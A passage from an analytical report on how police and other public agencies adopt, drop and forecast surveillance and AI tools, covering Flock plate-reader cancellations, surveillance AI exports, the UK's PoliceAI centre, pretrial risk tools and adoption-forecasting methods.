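San Diego shows how national and local causes can combine. *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract* (McWhinney, 2026) reports that a council committee voted unanimously on October 21 to advance a proposal to cancel the contract. Several council members changed their positions around the time the city learned that an officer may have used the cameras to track a domestic violence victim, according to an NBC 7 summary on PANA's page *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). PANA, a community group, had sued the city over the cameras. The national stories would have made such an allegation more believable, and after years of local campaigning, opponents were ready to use it.

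National news probably explains most of the jump in August, because no local event could have raised cancellations in so many states at once. Influence between governments probably helps explain which agencies left and when. To measure that influence, researchers would need a monthly list of Flock's customers, including those that stayed. They could then compare agencies whose neighbors had left with agencies in the same state and month whose neighbors had not.

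### Leaving Flock or leaving plate readers

A city that replaces Flock's cameras with another company's has changed vendors but still uses plate readers. Denver did this when it switched to Axon. Cleveland may do the same, since it extended its Flock contract for only six months and plans to seek bids for a new plate reader vendor in 2027, according to the ACLU.

Los Angeles is harder to classify. In July 2026, its police department announced that it would not renew its Flock contract because the terms gave the company ownership of the data. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) quotes the department's chief information officer, Dean Gialamas, who said the sticking point was "who owns the data" and what happens to it after collection. An inspector general's audit had also found that, in two months, the department investigated 161 car owners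 after Flock wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen.

In September, the department was still negotiating with Flock. The Institute doesn't list Los Angeles, though July news reports treated the announcement as a departure. The dispute looks more like bargaining over terms than a rejection of plate readers, but the city's Police Commission did make the next contract harder to sign by requiring public input and a commission vote on any new plate reader agreement.

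Other local governments refused a replacement. The city council in Englewood, Colorado, canceled its Flock contract and rejected Axon cameras. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that Albany, California, voted against a Motorola contract three days before its Flock contract expired, even though the new contract would have reduced the number of cameras. Pulaski County, Missouri, canceled Flock and decided not to sign with Axon. Tallahassee suspended its contracts with both Flock and Motorola.

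Tempe considered replacing Flock with another vendor, then decided against it. *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay* (Centers, 2026) reports that the city council approved a free 60-day trial of three Axon cameras in March as an alternative to Flock. When the city shut off its 33 Flock cameras in August, it said it would not hire another company. The free trial had made switching cheaper, but by then the city objected to the risk of misuse, which a new vendor would not remove.

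Nobody has a reliable count of how many cities switched vendors and how many gave up plate readers altogether, and the Institute's list leaves out cities that switched. That exclusion probably also helps explain why so few entries cite distrust of the vendor, since a city that distrusted only Flock could buy from another company and never appear on the list. Nearly every entry names Flock, which suggests that its reputation mattered as well as the technology, but Flock is also the most prominent seller and the one activists watch most closely.

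Cameras may stay on after an agency cancels its contract. *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* (Hughes, 2026) reports that some police departments have had to unplug or remove cameras themselves after Flock ignored requests to take them down. Asheville, North Carolina, canceled its contract, but other local governments' cameras remain inside the city. Other cancellations take effect later. Richmond's contract runs until July 2027, so its police can keep using the cameras for several more months.

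## Do the findings hold outside American police forces?

Some of the findings hold elsewhere. Money and workload also predict the use of new tools in other public bodies, and American states are more likely to score defendants with an algorithm when neighboring states do. Politics matters too, but which side favors a tool depends on what people expect it to do. The effects of an agency's size, neighbors and sales contacts probably shrink where a national government pays for tools and tests them, as the United Kingdom has begun to do. No study has covered all these settings with the same measures, so comparisons among them are rough.

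### How surveillance AI moves between countries

The widest international evidence comes from sales. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, revised April 2025) covers deals from 2008 to 2021 in which a company sold facial recognition or related technology to a government or business abroad. It includes business buyers because they often resell such systems to the state. The unit of study is therefore a country, and an import isn't the same as adoption by a police agency.

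The team started with the 1,300 sources behind a 2019 report on AI surveillance by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Software extracted the seller, the buyer and the year from each source, and at least one research assistant checked the result. Only 313 sources described an actual deal. The team then searched the websites and press coverage of every company in the Carnegie report and of surveillance companies in a financial database. The final dataset has 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. Most of the analysis uses only the 100 largest economies.

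These records rely on the companies' announcements, so they miss any sale that nobody publicized. Companies do announce deals that critics might attack, such as an American firm's sale to Kuwait and a Chinese firm's sale to Saudi Arabia. In case American firms were less likely to announce such sales, the researchers also compared China with the rest of the world excluding the United States and found very similar results.

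China made 250 of the deals, selling to 83 countries, and the United States made 215, selling to 57. Because China exports a lot in general, Beraja and colleagues used United Nations trade data to compare surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics. For a typical exporter, a surveillance AI deal with a given country was about 36 percentage points less likely than trade in one of the other technologies. For China, it was about 12 points more likely. They measure China's advantage as the difference, 47 points. The United States had the next largest advantage, more than 10 points smaller.

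It is clearer that China has an advantage than how large it is. The AI figures come from company announcements, while the figures for other technologies come from customs categories broad enough to include steam turbines. When the researchers analyzed China's exports alone, surveillance AI deals were much less common than China's trade in the other technologies, rather than more common. The baseline evidently shifts between estimates, so 47 points is a rough figure.

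### Which governments import, and when

Beraja and colleagues divided importing countries into mature democracies and a second group of autocracies and weak democracies. The second group was 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to import surveillance AI, relative to its imports of other advanced technologies. Mature democracies still bought more surveillance AI, averaging 18.2 deals each compared with 8.5 in the second group. Among countries of similar wealth and distance from the seller, the two groups were about equally likely to import surveillance AI, but the second group was less likely to import the other technologies.

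The political pattern is much stronger for Chinese sales. China was 22 points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, relative to its other advanced exports. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 42 points. American sales showed no such pattern. Surveillance AI was also the only one of the technologies compared that China sold disproportionately to less democratic governments, and Chinese foreign aid didn't explain the pattern. Three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had restricted sales on political or policing grounds, starting in 2018. The Chinese pattern existed before 2018, though it was smaller.

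The timing of imports is a further clue to motive. The researchers measured unrest using a database of protests, violence and other conflicts drawn from news reports. When unrest in a less democratic country rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, the country became 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import surveillance AI from China that year. That increase is large relative to these countries' average of 2.2 Chinese deals over the 14 years, or about one every six years. But its standard error is 4 to 5 points, so the true effect could be close to zero.

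Imports did not rise in the years before the unrest or in the two years after it. Unrest also did not predict imports by mature democracies, imports of American surveillance AI, or imports of other advanced technologies from China. Chinese arms sales followed a pattern similar to that of surveillance AI imports, but Chinese construction projects did not. These results are consistent with governments buying tools of control when they feel threatened.

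Beraja and colleagues think the lack of an earlier rise suggests that unrest caused the imports. But yearly data can't show which came first within a year. A government's decision to crack down could both provoke protests and lead it to sign a contract in the same few months.

The evidence on what happened after countries imported these tools is weaker still. Countries that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest also had larger declines in the quality of their elections. The researchers treat both as likely results of a move toward tighter political control and don't claim that one caused the other. Imports from the United States during unrest were associated with a similar but less certain decline. Of the 21 less democratic countries that imported the most Chinese AI in those years, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less.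 If the imports made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide in the same direction about 11 percent of the time.

The study is most relevant to how need and sellers affect the spread of police tools. Abroad, unrest is a reason to buy them, as crime is in an American police chief's budget request. Earlier work by the same researchers found that Chinese companies became more likely to export after winning contracts from police and other public security agencies at home, so one city's purchase can speed adoption in another country even if officials there don't know about it. The later study did not test whether importing countries influenced one another.

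### The United Kingdom moves the work to the center

England and Wales have 43 police forces, compared with more than 17,000 agencies in the United States, and even the smallest force employs hundreds of officers. Until recently, these 43 forces acquired AI much as American agencies do. According to the UK government factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), chief officers ran most projects themselves, paid for them from their forces' core funding, and answered to locally elected police and crime commissioners.

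Adoption has been uneven in the UK too. The Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology in November 2026, and its *New inquiry* (2026) quotes the government's concern about "patchy adoption across forces." Uneven adoption evidently doesn't require thousands of tiny departments. The quote doesn't show whether larger or richer forces adopted the technology first.

UK government funding for police AI has grown quickly. Since the 2024 election, the Home Office, the interior ministry, has given forces more than £50 million for specific AI projects, including vans for live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watch list. In January 2026, the government published a police reform plan, which its *White paper sets out reforms to policing* presents as the largest change to policing in two centuries. The plan adds £115 million for AI and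 automation over three years and £26 million for a national facial recognition system.

More than half of that money, £75 million, goes to PoliceAI, a national center that opened on June 10, 2026, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026). The center will test commercial and open-source products, adapt them for British police work, and publish a registry of the AI that forces use. It will also help forces pay for initial setup and training, and work on national purchases that should lower prices.

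Chief officers still decide when and how to use AI, and PoliceAI will not run the tools in daily policing or rule on whether a tool is ethical. But the government has centralized most of the work that comes before the decision, such as finding a product, checking whether it works, and negotiating a price.

In practice, the plan leaves less room for local choice than the formal rules do. Up to ten forces will pilot tools that sort and summarize digital evidence in 2026–27, and the government intends to extend them to every force in 2027. It announced that schedule before any pilot had produced results, so the results may affect how the tools work more than whether forces get them. Evidence tools aren't surveillance cameras, but the government is also paying for 40 more live facial recognition units. Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* describes this as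 an increase from 10 vans to 50. The launch announcement describes it as tripling capacity, which implies about 20 existing units, perhaps because that count includes units that forces bought themselves.

Reorganization may reduce local choice further. The plan would merge the 43 forces into fewer, larger ones under a more active Home Office, according to *Policing White Paper*, a response by the law reform charity JUSTICE. It would also create a National Police Service, which *Police.AI*, from the defense and security think tank RUSI, describes as a planned single home for procurement, data and technology. Investigators may soon be able to search far more widely, using tools in development with Palantir that would let them analyze mobile phone data with AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026). If every force joins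 a system because it was built centrally, the system will become more useful to its members without each force deciding whether to take part, as American towns do when they share plate reader data.

If the plan works, an agency's size, budget and technical staff should predict adoption less well than they do in the United States. Researchers would also find it harder to detect influence between forces, because if all 43 adopted a tool in the same year, there would be no differences in timing for a neighbor's choice to explain. Central funding has already helped 27 forces, nearly two-thirds of the total, use software that automates routine data entry. The Home Office has provided £10.1 million for this since 2023–24 and intends to bring in the remaining forces by the end of this Parliament.

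Central purchasing also spreads mistakes more widely, because a failed national purchase affects every force, while an American town can drop a bad product without affecting the next town. The Home Affairs Committee points to an abandoned attempt to modernize the Police National Database, which failed to meet acceptable "time, cost and quality standards." The committee is asking how much flexibility local police should keep and will accept evidence until February 2027.

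The National Policing Institute's *AI is already in your department. Is your department ready for it?* calls for a national AI adoption strategy in the United States and cites PoliceAI, the British center, as an example of how some are already ahead. PoliceAI has only begun its first pilots, so an American official who copied it now would be relying on its standing or design rather than on results.

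### Pretrial risk tools in the American states

After an arrest, a judge decides whether to hold the defendant in jail until trial. A pretrial risk tool estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date or face a new charge if released. Its designers use data on past defendants to give each predictive factor, such as criminal history, a weight, and the tool adds up the weights that apply to each new defendant. The tools can be simple, but like predictive policing, they use past records to make a forecast that guides a decision about a person.

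Wenzelburger and König, in *The liberal dream of smart detention?*, studied which of the 50 states used such a tool statewide from 2000 to 2020. A statewide tool was in use in 105 of the 1,050 state-years, which is 10 percent, though they report 7 percent. They estimated the odds of use with a logit equation.

States were more likely to use a tool if neighboring states did, if they spent more on police and prisons, if they had more prisoners per resident, and if they had more public debt. Wenzelburger and König interpret the last three as pressure to save money, since holding fewer people before trial costs less. States with a Democratic governor were also more likely to use a tool, while states with more violent crime were less likely to.

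In one version of the equation, a state with five neighbors had about 5.5 times the odds of using a tool when one neighbor already had one as when none did. Having a Democratic governor multiplied the odds by about 2.3, and an additional 100 violent crimes per 100,000 residents cut them roughly in half. Overall, neighbors and financial pressure made more difference than party.

The effect of having a Democratic governor shrank as Republicans held more seats in the legislature, until it was no longer distinguishable from zero. States where Democrats held the governorship and both chambers had about twice the odds of adoption as states where they held neither. This runs against a common view that these reforms are bipartisan. Wenzelburger and König argue that Republicans supported them mainly to save money, while Democrats also wanted to protect defendants' rights.

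The results are less precise than 1,050 rows suggest, because Wenzelburger and König coded a state as 1 in every year it used a tool, not just the year it adopted one. Virginia, the first state with a statewide tool, has had one since 2003, so one decision accounts for about 18 of the 105 years of use. The method also mixes reasons for adopting a tool with reasons for keeping it, which a standard event history analysis would have separated.

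The results also do not show why neighboring states matter. Wenzelburger and König acknowledge that statewide data can hardly reveal the mechanism. They mention professional associations and the Justice Reinvestment Initiative, a partnership among states, as possible channels. Either could lead neighboring states to adopt a tool at about the same time without one copying the other.

Some states reversed their decisions to use risk assessment tools. Alaska repealed its statewide tool. Utah did the same in early 2021, then reinstated its tool later that year with new rules. In Iowa, the legislature passed a budget bill requiring an end to a pilot, and the governor ended the pilot at the end of 2018. Idaho also halted its rollout. In 2020, California voters rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with a statewide tool. These reversals were partly about public safety, since a single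 violent crime by someone rated low-risk could damage the politicians who had supported the tool. Cancellations of plate readers were driven by fear of police misuse.

That difference probably explains why violent crime lowered the odds of adopting pretrial tools. Police departments present cameras as a response to crime, so more crime should strengthen the case for them. Supporters of pretrial tools presented them as a way to release more people safely, which is hard to defend when crime is high. Even the ACLU, now a leading opponent of plate readers, promoted pretrial tools in 2011 as a way to reduce racial bias, then changed its position after reports that the tools might discriminate.

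### Robots and ballistics software in crime laboratories

Crime laboratories test evidence for police and prosecutors. Most of their work is out of public view, so studying them shows what predicts adoption when councils, protesters and voters pay little attention. The Bureau of Justice Statistics asked laboratories about their technology in 2009 and 2014, and two studies used the answers from non-federal laboratories.

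The share of laboratories using robots, for example to process DNA samples, rose from 41 percent in 2009 to 54 percent in 2014. Whitford and colleagues found that a larger budget, more requests for testing and more professional accreditations all predicted use in both years, though the result for accreditation in 2009 was weak. In 2014, laboratories that sent some work to outside contractors were also more likely to use robots (63 percent versus 47 percent, with other traits held equal). Contractors may have introduced laboratories to new methods, or overloaded laboratories may have turned to both robots and contractors.

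The other study, *The uneven deployment of algorithms as tools in government* (2024), covers an expert system, a kind of AI that draws conclusions by applying rules to a store of knowledge. Crime laboratories use it to match bullets and cartridges to guns. It turns an image of a spent cartridge into a digital signature, then searches for similar ones through a national network. Whitford and Whitford found that the share of laboratories using the network fell from 48 percent in 2009 to 41 percent in 2014, while robots were spreading.

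Budget mattered most in 2009, when the predicted chance that a laboratory used the ballistics network ranged from nearly zero at the smallest budget to about 80 percent at the largest. By 2014, workload mattered more. The predicted chance ranged from nearly zero for the laboratory with the fewest requests to about 90 percent for the one with the most, while the range across budgets had narrowed to roughly 20 to 60 percent.

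The robotics study also shows budgets mattering less over time and requests mattering more. One explanation is that early adopters need money to spare, while later ones adopt because they can't keep up with their work. But the two studies use the same surveys and the same 269 and 271 laboratories, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Neither includes the number of staff, and larger laboratories have both bigger budgets and more requests, so these studies, like the police surveys, can't fully separate the effect of money from the effect of size.

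Laboratories that shared a parent organization with other laboratories were less likely to use the ballistics network themselves, by 8 percentage points in 2009 and 14 in 2014. Whitford and Whitford had expected the opposite but had allowed that laboratories might shift work to one another. A laboratory has little reason to do the matching if a sister site already does it, much as a police department has little reason to buy a facial recognition system it can borrow. The share of laboratories in such groups rose from 39 to 50 percent over the five years, but even with the 14-point gap, that increase accounts for only about 1.5 points of the decline.

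The survey also shows that people may know little about the tools their agencies use. Only 11 percent of laboratories in 2009 and 20 percent in 2014 reported using any expert system, although far more used the ballistics network, which is an expert system. Police surveys about "AI" or "predictive policing" probably undercount use in the same way. The next census, for 2020, left out the technology questions, so it can't be used to update these figures.

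### AI in other public offices

Recent surveys of public employees show a different route to adoption, in which some employees use AI that their organization has not adopted. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) reports that 36 percent of respondents in the UK worked for organizations that had adopted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States, 19 percent in the EU and just over 50 percent in South Africa. In all four, more respondents used AI than worked for organizations that had adopted it. The gap was widest in EU education, where 86 percent of respondents used AI and 22 percent said their organization had adopted it.

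Local government in the United States looks similar. Nearly half of about 2,000 state and local employees surveyed used AI at work, according to findings published by ICMA, an association of city and county managers. Gerald Young, a researcher at the institute that ran the survey, told ICMA that individual teams often drive that use without a mandate from leaders.

Chatbots can spread this way, but most surveillance tools need a contract, a budget and someone to install them, so we can learn little from these surveys about how agencies acquire cameras.

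Technical staff seem to help an organization move from individual use to official adoption. In the multi-country survey, 66 percent of respondents in technology and digital departments said their organization had adopted AI, compared with about 45 percent in economic and financial management and less than 40 percent in every other profession. But these are employees' reports, and technology staff are the most likely to know what their organization has adopted.

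In China, instructions from above have led local governments to adopt AI quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model in January 2025, and within two months governments in cities including Beijing and Shenzhen had adopted such tools, according to *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*, from the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group. The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (2025) reports that Zhengzhou's Communist Party chief urged senior officials to master the model and use it in making decisions. But adoption still depends on resources, even when an order replaces a local decision. The Jamestown Foundation found that many parts of the country lacked the computing power and energy for rapid adoption.

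Many governments now publish registers of the AI systems they use, and these registers have spread from country to country too. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) treats similar registers that appear close together in time and place as only a hint that one government influenced another. Showing influence requires evidence of a connection, such as a copied template, technical help or membership in the same professional network. Neither the pretrial study nor the trade study has such evidence.

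### What recurs, and what depends on local control

| Predictor | Evidence outside American police agencies | How much it depends on local control |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Larger budgets predicted robots and ballistics matching. Debt and high spending predicted pretrial tools. | Less important when a central government pays |
| Workload | More requests predicted both laboratory tools, and more prisoners predicted pretrial tools. | Probably little |
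| Neighbors' choices | They predicted pretrial tools. The trade and laboratory studies didn't test them. | Heavily, since neighbors must be free to choose |
| Crime or unrest | Unrest predicted imports from China by less democratic countries. Violent crime made pretrial tools less likely. | Varies with the purpose of the tool |
| Politics | Democratic control predicted pretrial tools. Less democratic governments bought disproportionately from China. | Moves to the national level where the center decides |
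| Access through another body | Laboratories in larger groups were less likely to do ballistics matching themselves. | Works under either arrangement |

Money and workload are the most consistent predictors of adoption, but the effect of money varies. Laboratories adopted tools when they had more money, while states adopted pretrial tools when they were short of money and hoped to save. An American police department could be in either position, which may be one reason the evidence on police budgets is mixed. A study would need to record both what an agency can spend and what it expects the tool to save.

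Workload is easier to interpret. Police departments rarely count it the way laboratories count requests, but calls for service, stolen cars or unsolved cases per detective would be reasonable substitutes. The laboratory studies found that workload mattered more as the tools matured, so workload may predict the later adopters of plate readers better than the first ones.

Politics and crime repeatedly predict adoption, but not always in the same direction. The same crime rate can make a camera seem necessary and a pretrial tool seem reckless, so a finding about one tool is a poor guide to another unless the two have similar supporters and opponents. Laws, such as the EU's restrictions on live facial recognition, also limit how politics can affect adoption.

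Neighboring agencies, agency size, chiefs and sales visits should matter most where local officials decide what to adopt, since all four affect adoption through that decision. In the United Kingdom, a vendor that persuades PoliceAI may reach all 43 forces at once, and a small force can use a product it could not have tested alone. It isn't yet known whether this will make adoption more even. The first real evidence will come when the pilots end and the tools go to forces that didn't volunteer for them.

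## How well can adoption be forecast?

The evidence best supports forecasts of which agencies will adopt a tool next, at least for groups of agencies rather than individual ones. Forecasts of how many agencies will have it by a certain date can be useful two or three years ahead. Early data give almost no indication of what share will still use it once adoption levels off.

### Which agency adopts next

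Few agencies adopt a given tool in any one year, so the share of correct predictions is a poor measure of forecast quality. In Berry and Berry's lottery data, states adopted a lottery in about 3 percent of state-years. A forecast of no adoption every time would have been right about 97 percent of the time without identifying any adopters.

The Brier score is a better measure. The forecaster gives each agency a probability of adopting. The score is the average, over all agencies, of the squared difference between that probability and what happened (1 for adopting, 0 for not). Lower scores are better.

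Suppose 5 of 100 agencies will adopt a tool next year. A forecaster who gives every agency a 5 percent chance gets a Brier score of 0.0475, where lower is better. Another forecaster knows that large agencies adopt more often, and gives 20 percent to each of the 15 large agencies and about 2.4 percent to each of the others. If three large agencies and two others adopt, the second forecaster's score is 0.0435, only 8 percent better. But contacting just the 15 large agencies would reach three of the five adopters.

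Agency size helps forecast which agencies will adopt a new tool, since large agencies have usually adopted first, but it helps less as the tool spreads. Nearly all of the largest sheriffs' offices had plate readers by 2020, so most first-time adopters since then must have been smaller.

Neighbors' choices are a less reliable predictor, according to Mallinson and Jansa. They tested how much the results of an event history analysis depend on when a researcher does the study. For each of 83 policies that at least 42 states eventually adopted, they estimated a model using only the early adoptions, then re-estimated it after each later year with new adoptions. For lotteries, the first model covered 1964 to 1973, by which time five states had adopted them, and the last ran to 2013, by which time 44 had.

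The estimated effect of neighbors changed sharply, sometimes from positive to negative, when the data included fewer than about 20 adopters. With more adopters, most estimates stabilized. But only 22 of the 83 policies (27 percent) ever showed a statistically significant neighbor effect. Some of those may be false positives, because testing each policy once would produce about four significant results by chance, and Mallinson and Jansa tested each policy many times.

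Statistical significance often changed from one model to the next, even when the data covered many adopters. For lotteries, the neighbor effect was significant from the second model on. For tougher shoplifting penalties, it was significant only in the second model. For laws protecting victims of sex crimes in court, it was not significant with 30 adopters, then became significant, lost significance at 40, and regained it by 48. That effect was also negative, meaning states with more adopting neighbors were less likely to adopt.

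One reason for these changes is that early and late adopters differ. Mallinson and Jansa describe a life course in which regional leaders and networks matter most early, while later adopters have fewer resources and respond more to the sense that a practice has become normal. For example, Hannah and Mallinson found in an early study that medical marijuana laws spread among ideologically similar states, but the pattern disappeared when they added later adoptions.

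Mallinson and Jansa used the same predictors for every policy, so a study designed for one policy might give steadier results. They also chose only policies that nearly every state adopted, so their study can't show how estimates behave when a policy stops spreading.

Twenty adopters are 40 percent of the states but only about 0.1 percent of American police agencies. A study of plate readers could therefore include thousands of adoptions and produce very precise estimates, yet cover only the early part of the tool's spread. Its results could still be wrong for the agencies that had not yet adopted, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the error that comes from differences between early and late adopters.

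Nobody seems to have published the most direct test of adoption forecasts for police technology, which would be to fit a model to adoptions through one year, have it rank the agencies most likely to adopt next, and check its ranking against the agencies that adopted the next year. Researchers could do this for any tool with known adoption dates.

### How many, and where it levels off

Forecasters often fit an S-shaped adoption curve, the logistic, to the first few years of data:

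share of agencies using the tool in year t = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. The number r sets how steep the curve is, and t0 is the year adoption reaches half the ceiling.

Suppose surveys find a tool in 5 percent of agencies in year 0, 8 percent in year 1 and 12.5 percent in year 2. An adoption curve that levels off at 90 percent and one that levels off at 40 percent both match these figures to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

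| Year | Share with a 90% ceiling | Share with a 40% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 8.0% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 12.4% |
| 3 | 19.0% | 17.8% |
| 4 | 27.6% | 23.6% |
| 5 | 38.1% | 28.8% |
| 8 | 69.2% | 37.4% |

The two curves are nearly identical at first because the ceiling has little effect until adoption gets closer to it. In this model, yearly growth is roughly r × share × (1 − share/K), where K is the ceiling. When the share is 8 percent, the last factor is 0.91 with a 90 percent ceiling and 0.80 with a 40 percent ceiling, and a slightly larger r for the lower ceiling makes up the difference.

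Small measurement errors can also greatly change the estimated ceiling. The figures 5, 8 and 12.5 percent exactly fit a logistic curve with a ceiling of 80 percent. If the last figure were 12 percent, the ceiling would be 32 percent. If it were 13 percent, the percentage growth rate would be rising, and no logistic curve would pass through all three points. A random survey of 400 agencies has a margin of error of about four points when the true share is near 25 percent, so it would probably be too imprecise to distinguish the two curves in the table until about year 5.

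Short forecasts do better in the same table. The two curves differ by about one point a year after the last survey and by four points after two years, so a forecaster who didn't know the ceiling would still have been roughly right.

Cure models estimate the chance that an agency will never adopt, but they don't solve the problem of predicting the adoption ceiling. Mallinson and Jansa warn that governments a cure model classifies as permanent non-adopters may adopt later if the politics change. They think these models are most useful once adoption has truly plateaued, but say it is hard to predict when that will happen.

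### Adding exits

The logistic curve never falls, but agencies do drop tools. A simple model accounts for this with two rates. Each year, a share h of the agencies without the tool adopt it (the hazard), and a share d of the agencies with it drop it. If s is the share of all agencies using the tool, then h × (1 − s) of all agencies adopt it and d × s drop it. The share using the tool stops changing when these are equal, at s = h / (h + d).

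With a hazard of 10 percent, the results are:

| Share of users that drop the tool each year | Share using it after 10 years | Share at which use settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 91% |
| 5% | 54% | 67% |

Exits barely affect the count in the first years, when there are few users to lose, but they strongly affect where use settles, so a forecast that ignores them may be accurate for several years and then far off. Agencies dropped plate readers at a rate of about 1.4 percent a year in the first half of 2026 and at an annual pace of 19 percent in August and September. With the same 10 percent adoption hazard, use would settle at 88 percent under the first rate and 34 percent under the second. The hazard probably fell during the backlash too, so even 34 percent may be too high if the backlash lasted.

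The formula also assumes that an agency that drops a tool is as likely to adopt it again as an agency that never had it. If agencies never readopt a tool they dropped, use eventually falls toward zero. With a 10 percent hazard and a 5 percent dropping rate, use would peak at about 52 percent in year 13 and fall to 34 percent by year 30.

### A forecast from 2011

Forecasters can also ask agencies what they plan to do. The Police Executive Research Forum, the association of police leaders, did this in March 2011, long enough ago that the plans can be checked against what happened. Its report, *How Are Innovations in Technology Transforming Policing?* (January 2012), found that 70 percent of responding agencies already used predictive policing and 90 percent planned to increase their use over the next five years. Even if every current user was among that 90 percent, at least two-thirds of the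 nonusers must have planned to start.

The definition of predictive policing was very broad: "the advanced use of information/technology to predict and prevent crime." The use agencies named most often was crime mapping software, with 24 mentions. Many of the agencies counted as users in 2011 were therefore doing what RAND's Shreveport trial would soon treat as the alternative to predictive policing.

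The breakdown of uses also gives 69 as the number of agencies that said they used predictive policing, but 70 percent of the roughly 70 agencies surveyed would be about 49. The 69 may be the number of agencies that answered the question.

The size of the forecast's error depends on how predictive policing is defined. If it means using predictive analytics software, the forecast did poorly. Only 28 percent of agencies with 250 or more officers reported using such software around 2014, and the best-known product had been discontinued by the end of 2023. The forecast did better under a broader definition, since 79 percent of the largest sheriffs' offices said in 2020 that they used data for predictive policing. Nobody seems to have followed up with the original agencies, so we can't tell how many carried out their plans.

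Later surveys of a wider range of places found much less use. *Likelihood of using predictive policing tools* reports a spring 2024 survey of Michigan local governments by CLOSUP, a University of Michigan center. Only 2 percent said the law enforcement agency serving them already used such tools, and 17 percent thought it likely to adopt them. But 51 percent didn't know, and local officials may be unaware of software their police use. In an undated Police Magazine reader survey, 26 percent said their agency used predictive policing and 21 percent didn't know.

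The sample explains part of the failure. Agencies in the 2011 survey averaged 949 officers, while most American police agencies have fewer than 25. Another reason is that a chief can say the department will do more with technology over five years without having to find the money, persuade a council or get officers to use the product.

In the same survey, agencies' plans predicted the growth of plate readers better than how they would be mounted. Seventy-one percent of the agencies had plate readers and 85 percent planned to get them or add more, and large agencies later bought many more. But the agencies also expected a quarter of their vehicles to have plate readers within five years, and much of the later growth came from cameras on poles.

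Legal changes can also disrupt agencies' plans. Eighty percent of the agencies expected to do more GPS tracking of suspects. In January 2012, the month the report came out, the Supreme Court ruled that attaching a GPS device to a suspect's car is a search under the Fourth Amendment. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Law enforcement survey results show increasing reliance on advanced technologies*, 45 percent planned to increase their use of facial recognition. In Oliver and Kugler's 2020 survey, fewer than 10 percent of local departments had access to it, although that survey covered many more small places.

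Surveys of police AI in 2026 have similar problems. The National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) reports that 83 percent of agencies at an April meeting had formally deployed at least one AI tool. Microsoft hosted the invitation-only meeting, which 13 mostly West Coast agencies attended. The brief also gives figures of 61 and 44 percent. All three percentages are possible with 18 respondents but not with 13, so they probably count people, with some agencies represented more than once.

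Other polls from the same spring gave much lower figures. At the police accreditation conference, 38 percent said their agency was using AI. *AI in Public Safety* (2026), a survey by the software company PowerDMS of 1,975 people in policing, corrections, emergency dispatch and fire services, found that 22.8 percent had used AI to support operations. These polls asked different people different questions, so the gaps between them don't show a trend.

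### Forecasting AI-written police reports

A more careful forecast has six steps: define adoption, choose comparison tools, set a base rate, adjust it for funding, vendors and network effects, allow for agencies that drop the tool, and score the forecast against the outcome. AI report-writing software is a useful test case because police agencies began using it only recently and nobody knows how far it will spread. It isn't a surveillance tool, but the same agencies adopt it, often from the same companies.

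Software of this kind drafts the narrative part of a police report, and the officer then corrects and signs it. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes three ways to supply the facts. The officer can type them in, answer questions aloud, or upload a body-worn camera recording, which the software transcribes and works from. In January 2025, the Justice Department's community policing office (COPS) named two companies that sold such software. Axon's Draft One uses technology from OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Truleo's Field Notes runs on an Amazon service.

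AI report-writing tools spread from a few early users to a modest number of agencies in about two years. An Oklahoma City sergeant was using Draft One in August 2024 (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024, *Cops are using AI to write reports*). By January 2026, departments from California to Hawaii were piloting such tools (Axios, 2026, *What AI means for the future of policing*). That September, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) still described the Michigan departments using AI to write reports as a "small but growing number."

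A forecast needs a clear definition of adoption, because the definition can change the measured rate by 20 percentage points. In 2013, 79 percent of the agencies in Mastrofski and Fridell's study had adopted broken windows policing, but only 59 percent had a formal policy on it. For AI-written reports, a workable definition is that the agency currently allows at least some officers to submit reports that AI has drafted.

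The definition of adoption shouldn't depend on a contract, because agencies can build such tools themselves. At the San Francisco meeting, one participant described a deputy who had spent two weekends building an app to transcribe interviews.

A forecast of how many reports AI writes would be harder to check than a forecast of whether an agency allows the tool, which a records officer can usually confirm with a yes or no. EFF found that the Lafayette police couldn't produce a list of their Draft One reports when someone asked for it. Axon was able to produce one for the police in Frederick, Colorado.

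The table lists four comparison tools from the same market, which can be used to set a base rate. The last column shows each tool's yearly gain in agencies, minus any that dropped it, as a share of the agencies that did not yet have it.

| Tool | Change in use | Yearly gain among remaining agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Plate readers, local police | About 17% in 2013 to 21% in 2020 | Under 1% |
| Ring police partnerships | 405 agencies in 2019 to over 2,600 in 2023 | About 3% |
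| Flock, all products | None in 2017 to about 5,000 agencies in 2026 | About 4% |
| Body-worn cameras | Up to a third of agencies in 2013 to nearly half in 2016 | About 7% |

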